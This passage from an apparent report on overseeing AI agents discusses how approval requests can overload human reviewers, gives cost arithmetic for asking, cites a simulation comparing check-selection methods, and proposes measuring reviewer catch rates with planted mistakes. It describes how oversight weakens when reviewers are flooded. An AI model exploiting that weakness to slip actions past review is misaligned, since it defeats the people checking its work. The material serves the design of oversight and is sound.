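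A broker could cap its customers' combined orders, but it can't see orders placed through other brokers. An exchange can see the total but can't easily tell which orders are mistakes. Outside markets, a limit of one message per agent likewise wouldn't protect the Philadelphia police from 10,000 agents that each sent one tip.

### Reviewers with too many requests

The five-class system that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per task. At that rate, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would get 1,600 requests, which would take about 27 hours to review at a minute each.

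A rushed reviewer probably catches fewer mistakes. For an action with a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss, asking someone who catches 90% of mistakes saves $18 on average. If too many requests reduce that rate to 20%, asking saves only $4, less than the $5 it costs. Requests about trivial actions can therefore make it pointless to ask about serious ones, so the cost of asking should include the losses reviewers miss because it takes their attention away from other requests.

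Agents can reduce the burden by using checks that take fewer resources when these are sufficient, such as trying a reversible change on a copy first. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, choosing checks by the resources they required sent 8.7% of actions to a person. A simpler method that gave the riskiest actions the strongest available check sent 12.6%. Serious errors occurred in 7.0% of tasks with the first method and 5.8% with the second. The simulation used assumed values for how well each check worked, including human approval, so it can't show how well reviewers would perform when tired.

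Chatrath and colleagues propose calculating the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still meet its target. A company could measure its own reviewers' success rate against that minimum by occasionally adding known mistakes to their queue, ideally late in the day.
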